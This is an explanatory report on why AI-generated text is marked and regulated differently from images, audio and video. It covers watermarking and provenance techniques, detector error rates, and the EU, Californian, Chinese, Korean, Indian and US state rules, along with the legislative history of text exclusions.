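# Why AI-Generated Text Is Regulated Differently from AI-Generated Images, Audio and Video

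## How can AI-generated content be marked, and what makes text harder?

Generative AI systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini produce text, images, audio and video that people often cannot tell from human work. Over the past few years, companies and lawmakers have tried to make this material recognisable with either a visible notice or a hidden signal that software can detect. They began with images, audio and video (together, "media") and turned to text later, and some laws still leave text out.

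When a chatbot generates a picture, the file can include a signed record naming the company that generated it, and the pixels can contain a faint pattern that usually remains if somebody removes the record. Anyone can upload the picture to a web page that checks for both. Text from the same chatbot is harder to mark. If somebody copies a paragraph from the chat window into an email, only the characters are copied, so there is no file to hold a record. A few dozen words also leave little room for a hidden pattern, so the reader has almost nothing to check.

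The *provenance* of a piece of content is information about where it came from and how people or software have changed it since. *AI Watermarking* (Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) analysed 49 bills, laws and policy papers from the United States and the European Union, and found that nearly all of them used "provenance" in this sense. But some used "watermarking" to mean only a hidden pattern, while others used it to mean any method of tracing content.

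A *label* is a notice that people can see or hear, and a *machine-readable mark* is a signal that software can find, whether or not people can. Marks usually come from the *provider*, which develops an AI system, puts it on the market and controls what goes into the output. The *deployer* uses the system professionally, as a newspaper does when it publishes an AI-written article, and usually adds the label because it controls what readers see. EU law divides the responsibilities the same way, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content*, a voluntary guide to compliance, has separate parts for providers and deployers.

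### Four techniques

Visible labels are the simplest way to mark AI-generated content. Snapchat puts a small ghost icon on images from its AI, and Meta puts a visible mark on photorealistic ones. People can read a label without special software, but they have to notice it. In the user tests behind the EU's new icons, versions with a written word such as "modified" did significantly better, according to *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), a summary by the law firm Freshfields. Labels are also easy to remove by cropping a corner or deleting a line, so they mostly help when the publisher wants to be open.

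*Signed metadata* is harder to fake. Metadata is information stored in a file alongside the content, such as a photograph's date and camera model, and anyone can normally alter it. Content Credentials, an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), add a cryptographic signature that reveals alterations. The coalition's steering committee includes Google, OpenAI, Sony and the Associated Press.

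The specification, C2PA's *Content Credentials*, uses a camera to explain the method. The camera records a set of statements about the photograph: details of the device, a thumbnail, and a *hash*, a short string computed from the image data that changes if the data changes. It bundles these statements, signs the bundle with a private key, and puts the signed bundle, called a manifest, in the image file. Later, a checking program verifies the signature and recomputes the hash. If the signature is valid and the hashes match, the viewer learns who signed the file and that nobody has altered the picture since. An AI image generator can do the same, with a statement that AI made the picture, and editing software can add a manifest for each change.

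A valid signature does not prove that the signer told the truth, and a picture without credentials may be authentic or AI-generated.

A *watermark* is a pattern embedded in the content itself. To watermark an image, software shifts pixel values by amounts too small to see, in a pattern that matching software can detect. In text, the watermark is a statistical pattern in the model's choice of words, which software can detect with a secret key. The best-known family of watermarks is Google DeepMind's SynthID, which has versions for text, images, audio and video.

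*Post-hoc detectors* are programs that estimate from style and statistics whether AI wrote a text or made a picture. They need no mark, so they could in principle catch output from providers who mark nothing. But Fábrega and colleagues describe them as prone to false alarms and easy to evade, and OpenAI shelved its own text classifier in 2023, according to Information Age's *Anthropic's Claude to watermark AI-generated text*.

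Puccetti (2026) describes two further options for text in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, the text volume of the European Commission's *Three studies on technical solutions to mark and detect AI-generated content* (2026). With logging, a provider keeps everything its model writes and searches the archive for a match. Structural marking builds a faint signal into the model's own parameters, and generally needs longer passages for reliable detection. It matters mostly for models that anyone can download, because their users can switch off an ordinary watermark.

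### Two layers on one picture

The techniques have different weaknesses, so providers combine them. OpenAI began attaching Content Credentials to its images in 2024. In May 2026 it added SynthID watermarks to images from ChatGPT, its coding agent Codex and its developer interface. OpenAI's announcement, *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), explains that metadata such as Content Credentials can disappear when people upload, resize, convert or screenshot a file. The watermark holds up better through a screenshot but contains much less information. C2PA's standard also allows a watermark to point to a stored copy of the manifest, so software can recover the full record after someone has stripped it from the file.

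At the same time, OpenAI released a public tool that checks images for both signals. At launch it covered only OpenAI's own images, so a positive result is strong evidence that an image came from OpenAI. When the tool finds neither signal, it gives no definite verdict, since someone may have removed them. The image could also have come from another company's model, so a negative result is weak evidence that it wasn't AI-generated.

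The EU's code requires providers to use at least two machine-readable layers of marking where no single technique is good enough, which in practice is most of the time. Freshfields notes an exception for free-form text, which needs only one layer because it cannot carry metadata. Text under 200 *tokens* (the words or parts of words that a language model produces), or perhaps 150 English words, needs no watermark.

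### Why text is a poorer carrier

The most obvious difficulty is that text often has no file to carry metadata. A PDF, Word document or web page can hold a signed credential much as a picture can, but the credential is lost when someone copies the words out, or photographs the page and runs text recognition on it. Chat output usually isn't in a document at all, and Puccetti sees no practical way to use metadata there. In its guidance for implementers, C2PA describes text as a format that does not support embedding and suggests storing the manifest elsewhere.

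Engineers have since tried to work around this. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character on a computer, includes 256 invisible "variation selectors", which normally choose between forms of the preceding character. Since a byte also has 256 possible values, software can translate a manifest byte by byte into these invisible characters and append them to a sentence, so that they are copied and pasted along with it. The PyPI code library *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* does this for plain text, and uses comment blocks or page tags for source code and HTML.

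Unicode specialists Constable and Hadley (2026) object to the scheme in *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, a note for the committee that maintains the Unicode standard. They argue that it breaks the rules for variation selectors, and point out that Unicode has abandoned earlier attempts to put information into invisible characters. They add that Microsoft would be arguing for plain text to fall outside enforcement of the EU rule, but concede that the scheme is unlikely to interfere with search or display. Puccetti's objection that a few lines of code remove all of these characters seems weightier. Correcting even a comma also invalidates a credential, because the credential certifies one exact wording.

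Because metadata is so fragile, marking depends mostly on watermarks, and text has less room to hide them than images do. A modest picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels contains three million colour values, and image watermarks can slightly change most of them without anybody noticing. *SpecGuard* (2025) hides 64 to 256 bits in an image, and at 128 bits its software recovers 99% of them while the picture looks almost unchanged. *What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking* (2026) reaches 4,096 bits, although only for undistorted images and without any training to withstand damage. A 200-word paragraph has only 200 words in which to hide a mark. According to *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe* (Souverain, 2025), the most common text watermarks store no message and support only a yes-or-no test for the mark.

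*ComMark* (2025), a method for watermarking models rather than their output, illustrates the difference between text and other media. For images, audio and video, it borrows from JPEG, MP3 and H.264 compression, which discard detail that people barely perceive. Text is made of discrete units and has no such detail. The nearest substitute the researchers found was to delete adjectives, auxiliary verbs, conjunctions and words like "the". The meaning may stay largely intact, as the researchers judge, but any reader would notice that the prose had been altered.

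How much room a text has for a watermark depends on its *entropy*, meaning how much choice the model has at the next token. There is almost none after "the capital of France is", but plenty in a short story. *Semantic Differentiation for Tackling Challenges in Watermarking Low-Entropy Constrained Generation Outputs* (2026) explains that an unnoticeable watermark needs redundancy, and therefore high entropy, so tasks that constrain the output are harder to mark. Factual answers and program code are among the most constrained cases. The paper still finds enough freedom across whole sequences to mark some constrained tasks. The first draft of the EU's code, *Prima bozza del Codice di condotta sulla trasparenza* (2025), also asks for technical advice on software code and very short texts.

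People also use text in pieces, for example by copying two sentences from a long answer into a message. A statistical pattern that was clear over a page may be undetectable in an excerpt that short. Puccetti lists this sensitivity to length as one of three main obstacles to adoption, alongside forgery and removal by paraphrase.

Mixed authorship also makes text harder to mark. A person might draft a letter, have a model tighten it, and then restore half of the original phrasing. When people edit an image with AI, the file can hold a record of each step, but the finished letter doesn't show which words came from the person and which from the model. The EU rule exempts systems that only assist with standard editing, though Puccetti points out that nobody has defined an assistive purpose. The first draft of the code asked deployers to sort content into "fully AI-generated" and "AI-assisted",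 but the final version dropped that common taxonomy.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

Checking a digital signature gives a yes-or-no result, but watermark detectors and post-hoc detectors return a score, so somebody has to choose a *threshold*, the score above which the software flags a text. In Puccetti's example, an unmarked passage scores 1.15 and a watermarked one 4.4, with the threshold at 4.0. With a threshold of 5.0, the software would have missed the watermarked passage.

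Two rates describe how well a given threshold works. The *true-positive rate* is the share of marked (or AI-written) texts that the detector flags, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of unmarked (or human-written) texts that it flags.

Suppose a property website receives 10,000 house descriptions, 1,000 written by a watermarking model and 9,000 by people. A detector with a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1% flags 800 of the machine-written texts and 90 of the human ones, so roughly one flag in ten is wrong. It misses the other 200 machine-written texts. Raising the detection threshold might cut the false-positive rate to 0.1% and the true-positive rate to 60%. The detector would then wrongly flag only 9 human texts but miss 400 machine-written ones.

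The share of flags that are correct also depends on how much of the text is AI-generated. If the model had written only 100 of the 10,000 descriptions, the original threshold would yield 80 correct flags and 99 wrong ones. More than half of the flags would be wrong, even though the detector's error rates had not changed.

The 80% and 1% figures are realistic. OpenAI's new text watermark achieves about the same on 200-token passages, but its detection rate falls sharply when words are changed, as reported in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026). The choice of threshold is only partly technical. Souverain treats it as a moral choice about which error people are more willing to accept. A website tidying its listings can reasonably choose a different threshold from an authority that imposes penalties.

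### The medium that marking reaches last

Text is very probably what AI systems produce most, since chatbots, search assistants and coding tools all work mainly in it, but companies have generally been late to mark it. Google is the main exception and already watermarks most of its AI text. Fábrega and colleagues found that, as of September 2025, companies tagged images most often. OpenAI marked images first, then audio in July 2026, then text in October 2026, and it marks text only in the EU. *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, published by OpenAI, still describes text watermarking as an early technology with "significant limitations". According to the law firm note Barnes & Thornburg's *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude's Text*, Anthropic has watermarked the text of every Claude model launched since 2 August 2026, when the EU rule took effect, and adds signed metadata only for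 supported file types.

The EU asks for two layers of marking on most media, one on longer free-form text and none on very short text, while California's AI Transparency Act omits text entirely. Marking rules therefore reach text least or latest, even though AI produces more of it than any other medium. The limits of text as a carrier of marks partly explain a lighter duty like the EU's, but they do not so easily explain why a legislature would impose no duty at all.

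## Which laws cover AI-generated text, and which leave it out?

Transparency laws in California and India cover only AI-generated images, audio and video, as do most American state laws on political deepfakes. China and South Korea also cover text. The European Union's rule for companies that supply AI systems treats text almost like any other medium, but its rule for organisations that publish AI output applies to only a small part of the text they publish.

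| Law | Media covered | Text covered | Who must act | Main exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | Images, audio, video | Yes | Providers | Standard editing, minor alterations, criminal investigation; source code and machine-to-machine output under the guidelines |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | Deepfakes | Only published text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Deployers | Text with human review and editorial responsibility; criminal investigation; lighter labels for art and satire |
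| California AI Transparency Act | Images, audio, video | No | Providers with over 1 million monthly users; large platforms from 2027 | Games, television, film and streaming without user-generated content |
| China's labelling measures | Images, audio, video, virtual scenes | Yes | Providers, platforms, users | No visible label if the user asks and the provider keeps logs |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Images, audio, video | Yes, with a stricter rule for realistic media | Companies offering AI products | Lighter notice for artistic works |
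| India's IT Rules | Realistic images, audio, video | No | AI tools and social media platforms | Routine editing, ordinary documents, accessibility |
| US state election laws | Usually images, audio, video | Rarely | Campaigns and advertisers | Vary; often news coverage and satire |

### The EU duty to mark output

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act covers synthetic text as well as synthetic audio, images and video. Providers of systems that generate or manipulate this content must ensure that the output carries a machine-readable mark and can be detected as artificial. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a provider that marks its output but offers no means of detection has not complied. The rule also applies to providers outside the EU if people in the EU use the output, although incidental or unforeseeable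 use is not enough on its own.

The article does not distinguish text from other media. It requires technical solutions that are effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible, and lets providers take account of the limits of each type of content, the cost and the state of the art. Much of the EU's lighter treatment of text is based on that clause. The Commission reads feasibility as an objective standard, so a small company can't use a lack of staff as an excuse. But providers don't have to adopt techniques that are still experimental or not yet on the market.

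The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority. When the European Commission (2026) approved their content on 20 July, it noted that they would apply only after formal adoption, once all translations were available. Its web page, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), now describes them as adopted and offers them in 23 languages.

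### Where the marking duty stops

The European Commission defines text as a sequence of characters or numbers that people can read and understand. It considers the purpose of Article 50(2) to be protecting people from deception, so it excludes text that people are not meant to read or act on.

The most important exclusion is source code. This exclusion covers programming languages, database queries, configuration files and scripts, and can extend to comments in ordinary English if they form an integral part of the code. Since programming is one of the main uses of language models, it probably removes a large share of machine-written text from the rule. The rule also excludes messages that AI systems send only to each other and very short outputs such as single words, image captions and button labels.

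Companies get a narrower exclusion for internal technical documents. The output must be strictly technical, only a limited and pre-defined group of staff may see it, and the company must not intend to share it outside. An AI-written maintenance instruction for a factory's own engineers would qualify, unless the company put it in a customer manual.

Article 50(2) also exempts assistance with *standard editing* and changes that do not substantially alter what the user supplied. The guidelines partly answer Puccetti's objection that nobody had defined an assistive purpose, though mostly through examples rather than a test. Standard editing includes correcting grammar and spelling, and light polishing that keeps the style and message intact. Summaries, and paraphrases that change style, structure and meaning, do not qualify and must be marked. The Commission treats machine translation as exempt,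 so a machine-translated novel needs no mark.

The exemption depends on what the system did to a particular text. The same chatbot may correct the commas in a letter for one request and rewrite the whole letter for the next, and only the rewritten version must be marked. The provider must therefore either tell these requests apart or mark all the chatbot's output. Adding some human writing doesn't remove the duty, because the Commission counts content that mixes human and AI work as synthetic.

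### The EU duty to label what people see

Article 50(4) requires deployers to disclose AI use in a way that people can notice without special tools. It applies only to professional use, so someone who posts AI-written comments as a hobby has no duty under it. Neither does a social media platform that only passes on other people's content, although the Commission encourages platforms to preserve any marks on that content.

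The article has separate rules for deepfakes and for text because the Act's definition of a deepfake omits text. A *deepfake* is AI-generated or manipulated "image, audio or video content" that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. An AI-fabricated recording of a minister resigning is therefore a deepfake, but a convincing fake resignation letter in plain text is not. An AI-generated photograph of the same letter on ministry paper might be one.

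The letter could still fall under the rule for text, which applies when a deployer publishes text to inform the public on a matter of public interest. The European Commission interprets publication as making the text available to a fairly large and indeterminate number of unrelated readers, whether or not they pay. Private correspondence, internal company documents and messages to a small closed group do not count. Informing the public means communicating knowledge, opinions or facts.

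The Commission interprets public interest broadly to include politics, public services, justice, health, the environment, consumer safety, and any economic, scientific or cultural development that people might reasonably debate. Its examples include an AI summary of a newspaper's report on a town council decision, an article comparing diets for a disease, a listed company's report to investors, and a storm warning on a weather service's social media account. The rule doesn't cover fantasy novels or most advertising copy. A news summary that a chatbot writes for one user is also excluded because it isn't published.

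Even when all three conditions hold, the deployer needs no label if a person has reviewed the text or an editor has controlled it, and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. A reviewer with relevant knowledge must examine the substance and, at a minimum, check the facts. Correcting the spelling or having a second AI system review the text is not enough. If an AI system makes a substantive change after the editor has signed off, the exemption lapses. The responsible person or body should also publish a name and contact details where readers can easily find them.

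Newspapers already do most of the checking that lets AI-written text go unlabelled in the EU. Munch (2026), in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, a note for the European Audiovisual Observatory, explains that media companies that sign the EU's code can rely on their existing editorial procedures. The label will therefore appear mostly on text that nobody has checked. Readers who see no label learn little about whether AI wrote an article, because even a fully AI-written piece needs no label if an editor has properly checked it.

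Deepfakes have no equivalent exemption. An editor who carefully checks an AI-made video of a real politician must still label it if it looks authentic. Creators of plainly artistic or satirical deepfakes must also disclose them, but may do so less obtrusively.

Articles 50(2) and 50(4) can treat the same translated text differently. The guidelines exempt machine translation from marking under Article 50(2), but they list a translated article among the texts that need no label under Article 50(4) because a person has reviewed them. This implies that an unreviewed translation could need a label. A news site that publishes unreviewed machine translations may therefore have to label them, even though the provider of the translation tool does not have to mark them.

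### The Code of Practice

Article 50 sets out general requirements, and the voluntary Code of Practice of 10 June 2026 turns them into specific measures. According to the European Commission, six independent experts led the drafting, which involved more than 187 participants from companies, universities, civil society, rightsholders and governments. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, then confirmed that the code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. The Commission reports that about 190 companies and organisations had signed by the end of July.

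The code makes two exceptions to its two-layer rule. Free-form text needs only a watermark, or none if it is under 200 tokens. The other exception, Freshfields notes, is for AI systems inside closed physical products, such as a car's navigation system.

The 200-token threshold exempts more text than the guidelines, which exclude only very short outputs such as single words and captions. A 120-word product review therefore seems to fall within Article 50(2), but a signatory need not watermark it. The difference could matter to a company that has not signed, since it must show by other means that its approach is adequate.

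The code also lets providers restrict access to their detectors for free-form text, where weak results could mislead people. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026) note in *Watermarking* that providers must still offer useful access, especially to verified experts with a legitimate need, and may restrict access only until sufficiently reliable detectors exist. The law firm PLMJ describes the result as detection for specialists.

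This permission fits awkwardly with the guidelines, which require providers to make the means of detection available to anyone who may encounter the content. The Commission defines "first exposure" as the moment when a person who wants to check something opens the detector. A person can probably check an image, but the detector needed to check an article may be closed to the public. The feasibility clause is the most likely way to reconcile the two texts, though no court has tested it.

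By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their watermark detection systems work with those of other providers. Until common standards exist, the Commission lets a provider use its own detector or a shared one, provided that it works with other providers' detectors. Signatories must also test their marks on texts of different lengths and subjects, and after ordinary changes such as word substitution, paraphrase, and translation into another language and back. People who run a check should be able to download a digitally signed result.

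Delbianco and colleagues point out that signing creates no legal presumption of compliance. Signing still helps companies, because regulators will concentrate on whether signatories keep to the code and may treat adherence as a reason to reduce a fine. The Commission expects companies that don't sign to explain their own methods, for example by comparing them with the code measure by measure, and warns that they may receive more requests for information.

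### When the EU rules apply, and who enforces them

Article 50 of the AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an online edition of the official text. The regulation gave providers of systems on the market before 2 August until 2 December 2026 to meet the marking duty for images, audio, video and text. It did not extend the deadline for the duty to label or the duty to tell people that they are talking to a machine. The extension has now expired, so providers must mark text from both old and new systems.

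For material made before 2 August, the rules are slightly stricter for text than for deepfakes. The European Commission does not require labels on deepfakes generated before that date, but it exempts earlier AI-written text only if the deployer also published it before then. If AI drafted an article in June and a website published it in September, the article needs a label unless a person reviewed it.

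Under the amended Act, the Commission's AI Office alone supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, including the main chatbots. It also supervises AI systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most other deployers, so 27 countries could differ over how much checking counts as human review. Breaching either duty can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies.

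### California: text in the definition, not in the duties

California's law also took effect on 2 August 2026. The state passed it in 2024 as SB 942, and in October 2025 a second bill, AB 853, postponed its start and added duties for other companies. The California Business and Professions Code's *AI Transparency Act* (2024) defines a generative AI system as one that can produce synthetic content "including text, images, video, and audio". The Act covers any provider whose system is publicly accessible in California and has more than a million monthly visitors or users. A company whose only product is a popular text chatbot therefore fits the definition of a covered provider.

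The Act requires almost nothing of it, however, because each of the main duties covers only image, video and audio content. Providers must offer a free tool that checks whether their system created or altered such content, and must give users the option of adding a visible notice. They must also include a hidden disclosure with the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier, as far as this is technically feasible and reasonable. If a company licenses its system to others, the contract must require them to keep the system's disclosure capability, and the provider must revoke the licence within 96 hours of discovering that a licensee has removed it. Each day of violation carries a $5,000 penalty.

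These disclosures would be hard to put in text even if the Act required them. Fábrega and colleagues note that text watermarks can typically hold only a few bits, too few for a company name, version number and date. The EU code requires only a detectable mark in text, which need not contain a message.

AB 853's additions use broader wording that does not limit "content" to images, audio and video. From 1 January 2027, social media platforms, file-sharing services, search engines and mass messaging services with more than 2 million monthly users must check the content they distribute for standard provenance data, show users what they find, and not knowingly remove it. Read literally, the duty would cover a PDF or web page with signed Content Credentials. It would rarely help with ordinary posts, which carry no such data.

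A rule for websites that host downloadable AI models, also due to start on 1 January 2027, is less clear. It bars these sites from knowingly offering a generative AI system that does not place the disclosures the Act requires. A text-only model places none but still counts as a generative AI system. The sensible reading is that the Act requires no disclosure from such a model, so hosting it breaks no rule. The drafters could have made that explicit by naming the media covered, as they did for recording devices, which must offer provenance data for photographs, audio and video from 2028.

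### China, South Korea and India

China has the broadest rules for text. The Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies issued the Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content in March 2025, which took effect that September. The definition of synthetic content covers text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes. Providers of chatbots, writing tools and similar services must place a visible notice at the beginning, end or a suitable point in the middle of generated text, or display one in the interface around it. If users can download, copy or export the output, the file must include the notice too.

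Chinese providers must also add a hidden label to the file's metadata, giving the provider's name or code and a reference number. The measures encourage watermarks but do not require them. Pasted text loses its metadata, so labeling text depends mainly on the visible notice, which the measures forbid people to remove maliciously.

Social media platforms in China must check the metadata of what users post and add their own notice. They describe content as AI-generated when the metadata confirms it, as possibly AI-generated when only the user has declared it, and as suspected AI-generated when the platform has found only traces of generation. Users must declare AI content when they post it. The measures have no equivalent of the EU's exemption for reviewed articles, but a provider may supply unlabelled output if the user asks for it and accepts responsibility for labelling. The provider must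 then keep logs for at least six months.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, defines generative AI as systems that produce text, sound, pictures, video and other outputs. Companies that offer generative AI must tell users in advance that the product uses it and must indicate that the output is AI-generated. Both duties cover text. The law is stricter for sound, images and video that people would find hard to distinguish from reality, and requires companies to disclose their origin in a way that users can clearly recognise. The implementing decree lets companies use a machine-readable mark for ordinary output if they also tell the user at least once. The government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, so the text rule has had little enforcement so far.

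India amended its Information Technology Rules in February 2026 to cover "synthetically generated information", defined as audio, visual or audio-visual material that looks real and shows a person or event in a way people are likely to mistake for the real thing. Providers of AI tools must label such material prominently and, where feasible, embed permanent metadata or a similar provenance record. Large social media platforms must ask users whether a post is synthetic and take technical steps to verify the answer.

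Plain text does not meet India's definition of synthetic material, and the rules separately exempt the routine, good-faith preparation of documents, presentations and PDFs. The rules also require AI tools to prevent synthetic material that amounts to a false document or false electronic record. This could cover a generated image of a forged certificate, but an invented news story in plain text would need no label.

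### Political deepfakes and the American bills

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU rule, and the state laws on AI in politics mostly target faked recordings and pictures of candidates. Texas, one of the first states to act, covered only video in its 2019 law. Wisconsin's disclosure rule for campaign advertising applies to audio and video. Utah's applies to audio and visual material. Colorado's covers images, video, audio and multimedia that falsely show someone saying or doing something. Florida's law also covers "other digital content", but only if it appears to depict a real person doing something that did not happen.

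New York is a partial exception. Its election law lists text alongside images, video and audio in the definition of materially deceptive media. But the material must also be visually or audibly indistinguishable from reality, a test that fits text poorly. A fake screenshot of a candidate's message might meet it, but an AI-written pamphlet full of false claims probably would not. In most states, a campaign can send voters AI-written letters without disclosing that AI wrote them, but needs a disclaimer if it clones an opponent's voice.

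Fábrega and colleagues studied the bills behind laws of this kind. They searched legislative trackers and official websites for documents from January 2022 to early January 2025, using terms such as "watermarking", "deepfakes" and "provenance". Two researchers read and classified the results, with close agreement. Of their 49 documents, 43 were bills or laws, with 32 from 18 US states, ten from Congress, and one from the EU, the AI Act. Only seven became law. Most of the others expired when a legislative session ended, so the counts describe what legislators proposed more than what companies must do.

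Twenty-six of the 43 documents put the duty to disclose on the people who use AI tools, and 14 put it on the companies that supply the models. The EU AI Act does both. Five of the seven enacted laws place a duty on users. Every document that puts a duty on users limits it to a specific context, most often elections, which are the subject of 17 bills. The bills that regulate the model suppliers apply to AI output in general. Ten documents call for official standards, and seven forbid removing disclosures.

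Duties on users are harder to enforce, because a state must watch every campaign and advertiser instead of a few large companies. These duties can also require technical skill. Colorado requires anyone who publishes a political deepfake to add metadata naming the tool and the time of creation. Fábrega and colleagues doubt most users could do this.

The provider bills have the opposite weakness, especially for text, because they tend to require a disclosure on every output, including answers whose wording is too predictable to hold a hidden one. HR 3831, a failed bill in Congress, would have avoided this problem by requiring a fixed disclaimer on any AI output, but users could have deleted it. The EU's feasibility clause allows for cases where marking is impossible.

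The study does not count how many of the 43 documents cover text. It classifies them by how much AI involvement brings content under a bill, where the bill applies and who must act, but not by medium. Some bills are also unclear about whether they cover text. Pennsylvania's H 2660 covered AI-generated text, but it defined a watermark as a mark on an image, simulation or video and required the mark to cover 30% of the content at at least 50% opacity.

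## What reasons do lawmakers give for treating text differently?

Lawmakers have put few of their reasons in writing. A California legislative committee recorded one reason, that providers could not yet mark text at scale. India's draft rules covered text but the final rules do not, and the government explained only that the rules respond to deepfakes. The EU's legislators defended the exemption for editing tools on grounds of proportionality, but they restated the exemption for reviewed articles in the recitals without explaining it. Lawyers, trade bodies and campaigners have supplied most of the other arguments, often in letters asking for changes.

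### How text dropped out of California's bill

Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 942, which became the AI Transparency Act, in January 2024. Two of the bill's three main duties covered text that spring, but by late August none did.

| Version (2024) | Detection tool | Visible notice | Hidden mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 March, 16 May | Text, images, audio, video | Text, images, video | Images, audio, video |
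| 20 June, 3 July | Images, audio, video, "other digital content" | Same as the tool | Same as the tool |
| 19 August, final law | Images, audio, video | Images, audio, video | Images, audio, video |

The May draft of the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) required each large provider to run a public tool for checking whether its system had produced a given text. It also required generated text to carry a conspicuous notice, but not a hidden mark.

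A coalition led by TechNet, a trade association for technology companies, wrote in a letter of 9 April that "there isn't a program that can watermark text" (TechNet, 2024). It called compliance impossible and asked senators to remove the references to text watermarking. However, researchers had already published working text watermarks in early 2023. The coalition's objection to the detection tool was stronger, because a provider that neither marks its text nor stores it can only guess from style whether it generated a given text.

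TechNet's *Floor Alert* (2024) repeated the request in May, but the Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1, still covering text. Its sponsor, Senator Josh Becker, may not have thought of it as a text bill, since his office's press release, *Senate Advances Groundbreaking A.I. Transparency Bill, Empowering Consumers to Identify AI-Generated Content*, mentions labels only on images, videos and audio.

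By 11 June the coalition had softened its claim. TechNet told the Assembly that text watermarking was "still in its infancy" and that the duty was "nearly impossible" to meet, but it no longer asked for the references to be removed. This may be because Google had announced a text watermark for Gemini in the meantime.

A week later the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection took up a rewritten bill that no longer named text in any duty and made the visible notice optional. In its analysis, *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), the committee explained that embedding disclosures in text was "not yet feasible at scale". It also warned that someone could read "other digital content" to include text, and suggested clarifying the phrase. Under that reading, the June wording would have extended the hidden mark to text for the first time. On 19 August the California Legislature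 replaced the phrase with wording limited to image, video and audio content, probably because of the committee's warning, though the amendment doesn't include a reason.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) helps explain why the final law still mentions text in its definition of a generative AI system. The committee had suggested borrowing the definition from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which lists text as an output of such systems. The bill's drafters adopted nearly the same wording and kept it when they narrowed the bill's duties.

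### Does feasibility justify leaving text out completely?

Dropping text from the detection tool was defensible in June 2024. Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group, had told legislators that one large detector classified parts of the US Constitution as likely AI-generated, and the group expected such tools to often flag writing by non-native English speakers. The committee replied that a provider would only have to recognise its own output, which is easier. But for unmarked text, a provider's tool could easily have become another unreliable post-hoc detector.

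The other two duties are harder to explain this way. A chatbot can add "written by AI" to an answer without any new technology. Users could delete the words, but the law requires a visible notice to be permanent only as far as technically feasible. The duty to add hidden disclosures has a similar qualification, so California could have kept text in the law and relied on such qualifications, as the EU did.

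The coalition's evidence that watermarks were unreliable was also about images. In its letters, it cited University of Maryland researchers who broke every watermark then available and planted fake ones in genuine pictures, and it noted that cropping or a screenshot could defeat some marks. Legislators kept images in the bill anyway. Becker's answer, which the Senate committee printed, was that watermarks would not stop all abuse but would give some protection, an argument that could also be made for text.

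The committee even suggested logging as a method that would work for text, perhaps storing hashes instead of the full output. A simple hash would no longer match if someone changed a comma, but it would also fail for a resized picture.

Industry claims about feasibility also deserve some skepticism, because companies have a commercial interest in the outcome. Fábrega and colleagues think providers may believe that disclosures discourage people from using their tools, and expect providers to put other priorities ahead of transparency unless they face outside pressure.

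In June 2026, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection repeated almost word for word its 2024 remark that how to watermark text was "far less clear" than for images and video (*California AI Transparency Act*, 2026). This reason was dated by then, since Google had been watermarking text for about two years and the EU's marking duty was due to take effect in less than seven weeks. The committee was considering SB 1000, a bill to extend the Act to smaller providers and remove the optional visible notice. None of the changes the committee listed would have extended the Act to text.

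TechNet also changed its position. In 2024 it wanted lawmakers to prioritize disclosure to consumers while watermarks matured. In 2026 it praised SB 1000 for prioritizing hidden disclosures over visible labels, which it now called unfeasible.

### India's change of scope

In October 2025, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology published draft rules covering any "information" created or altered by computer in a way that reasonably appeared authentic or true. The draft did not name a medium, and Mondaq's *AI and Accountability*, a legal commentary, concludes that AI-generated text on its own could have qualified.

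Most of the criticism was that the definition was too broad. Aryan (2025) reports in *AI content norms unimplementable* that the Internet and Mobile Association of India, which represents online companies, said the definition would catch routine, good-faith editing of images, audio-visual material and text in journalism, advertising, education and research. The Data Security Council of India also called it overly broad. Mondaq's *Drafting Deepfake Defences* warned that it might cover basic photo filters and AI-assisted writing. WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works with video, recommended a narrower definition focused on intent.

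According to Nishith Desai Associates' *AI Generated Content and Combating Deepfakes* (2026), the ministry's published answers to common questions confirm that the final rules of February 2026 dropped text. In those answers, the ministry also attributes the rules to the ease of making realistic synthetic audio-visual content, including deepfakes. Commentators have inferred from this explanation of the rules why text was dropped. *AI and Accountability* treats the narrower scope as a return to the ministry's main aim of controlling deepfakes, whereas Mondaq's *MeitY Notifies the IT Amendment Rules 2026* presents it as a response to complaints about the draft definition.

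Both explanations are probably true, but the complaints explain less. The final rules separately exempt routine editing and the good-faith preparation of documents, so the ministry could have protected ordinary AI-assisted writing without excluding all text. Excluding all text also means the rules don't cover an invented news story written entirely by a model, and a focus on deepfakes explains that better than a concern about editing does.

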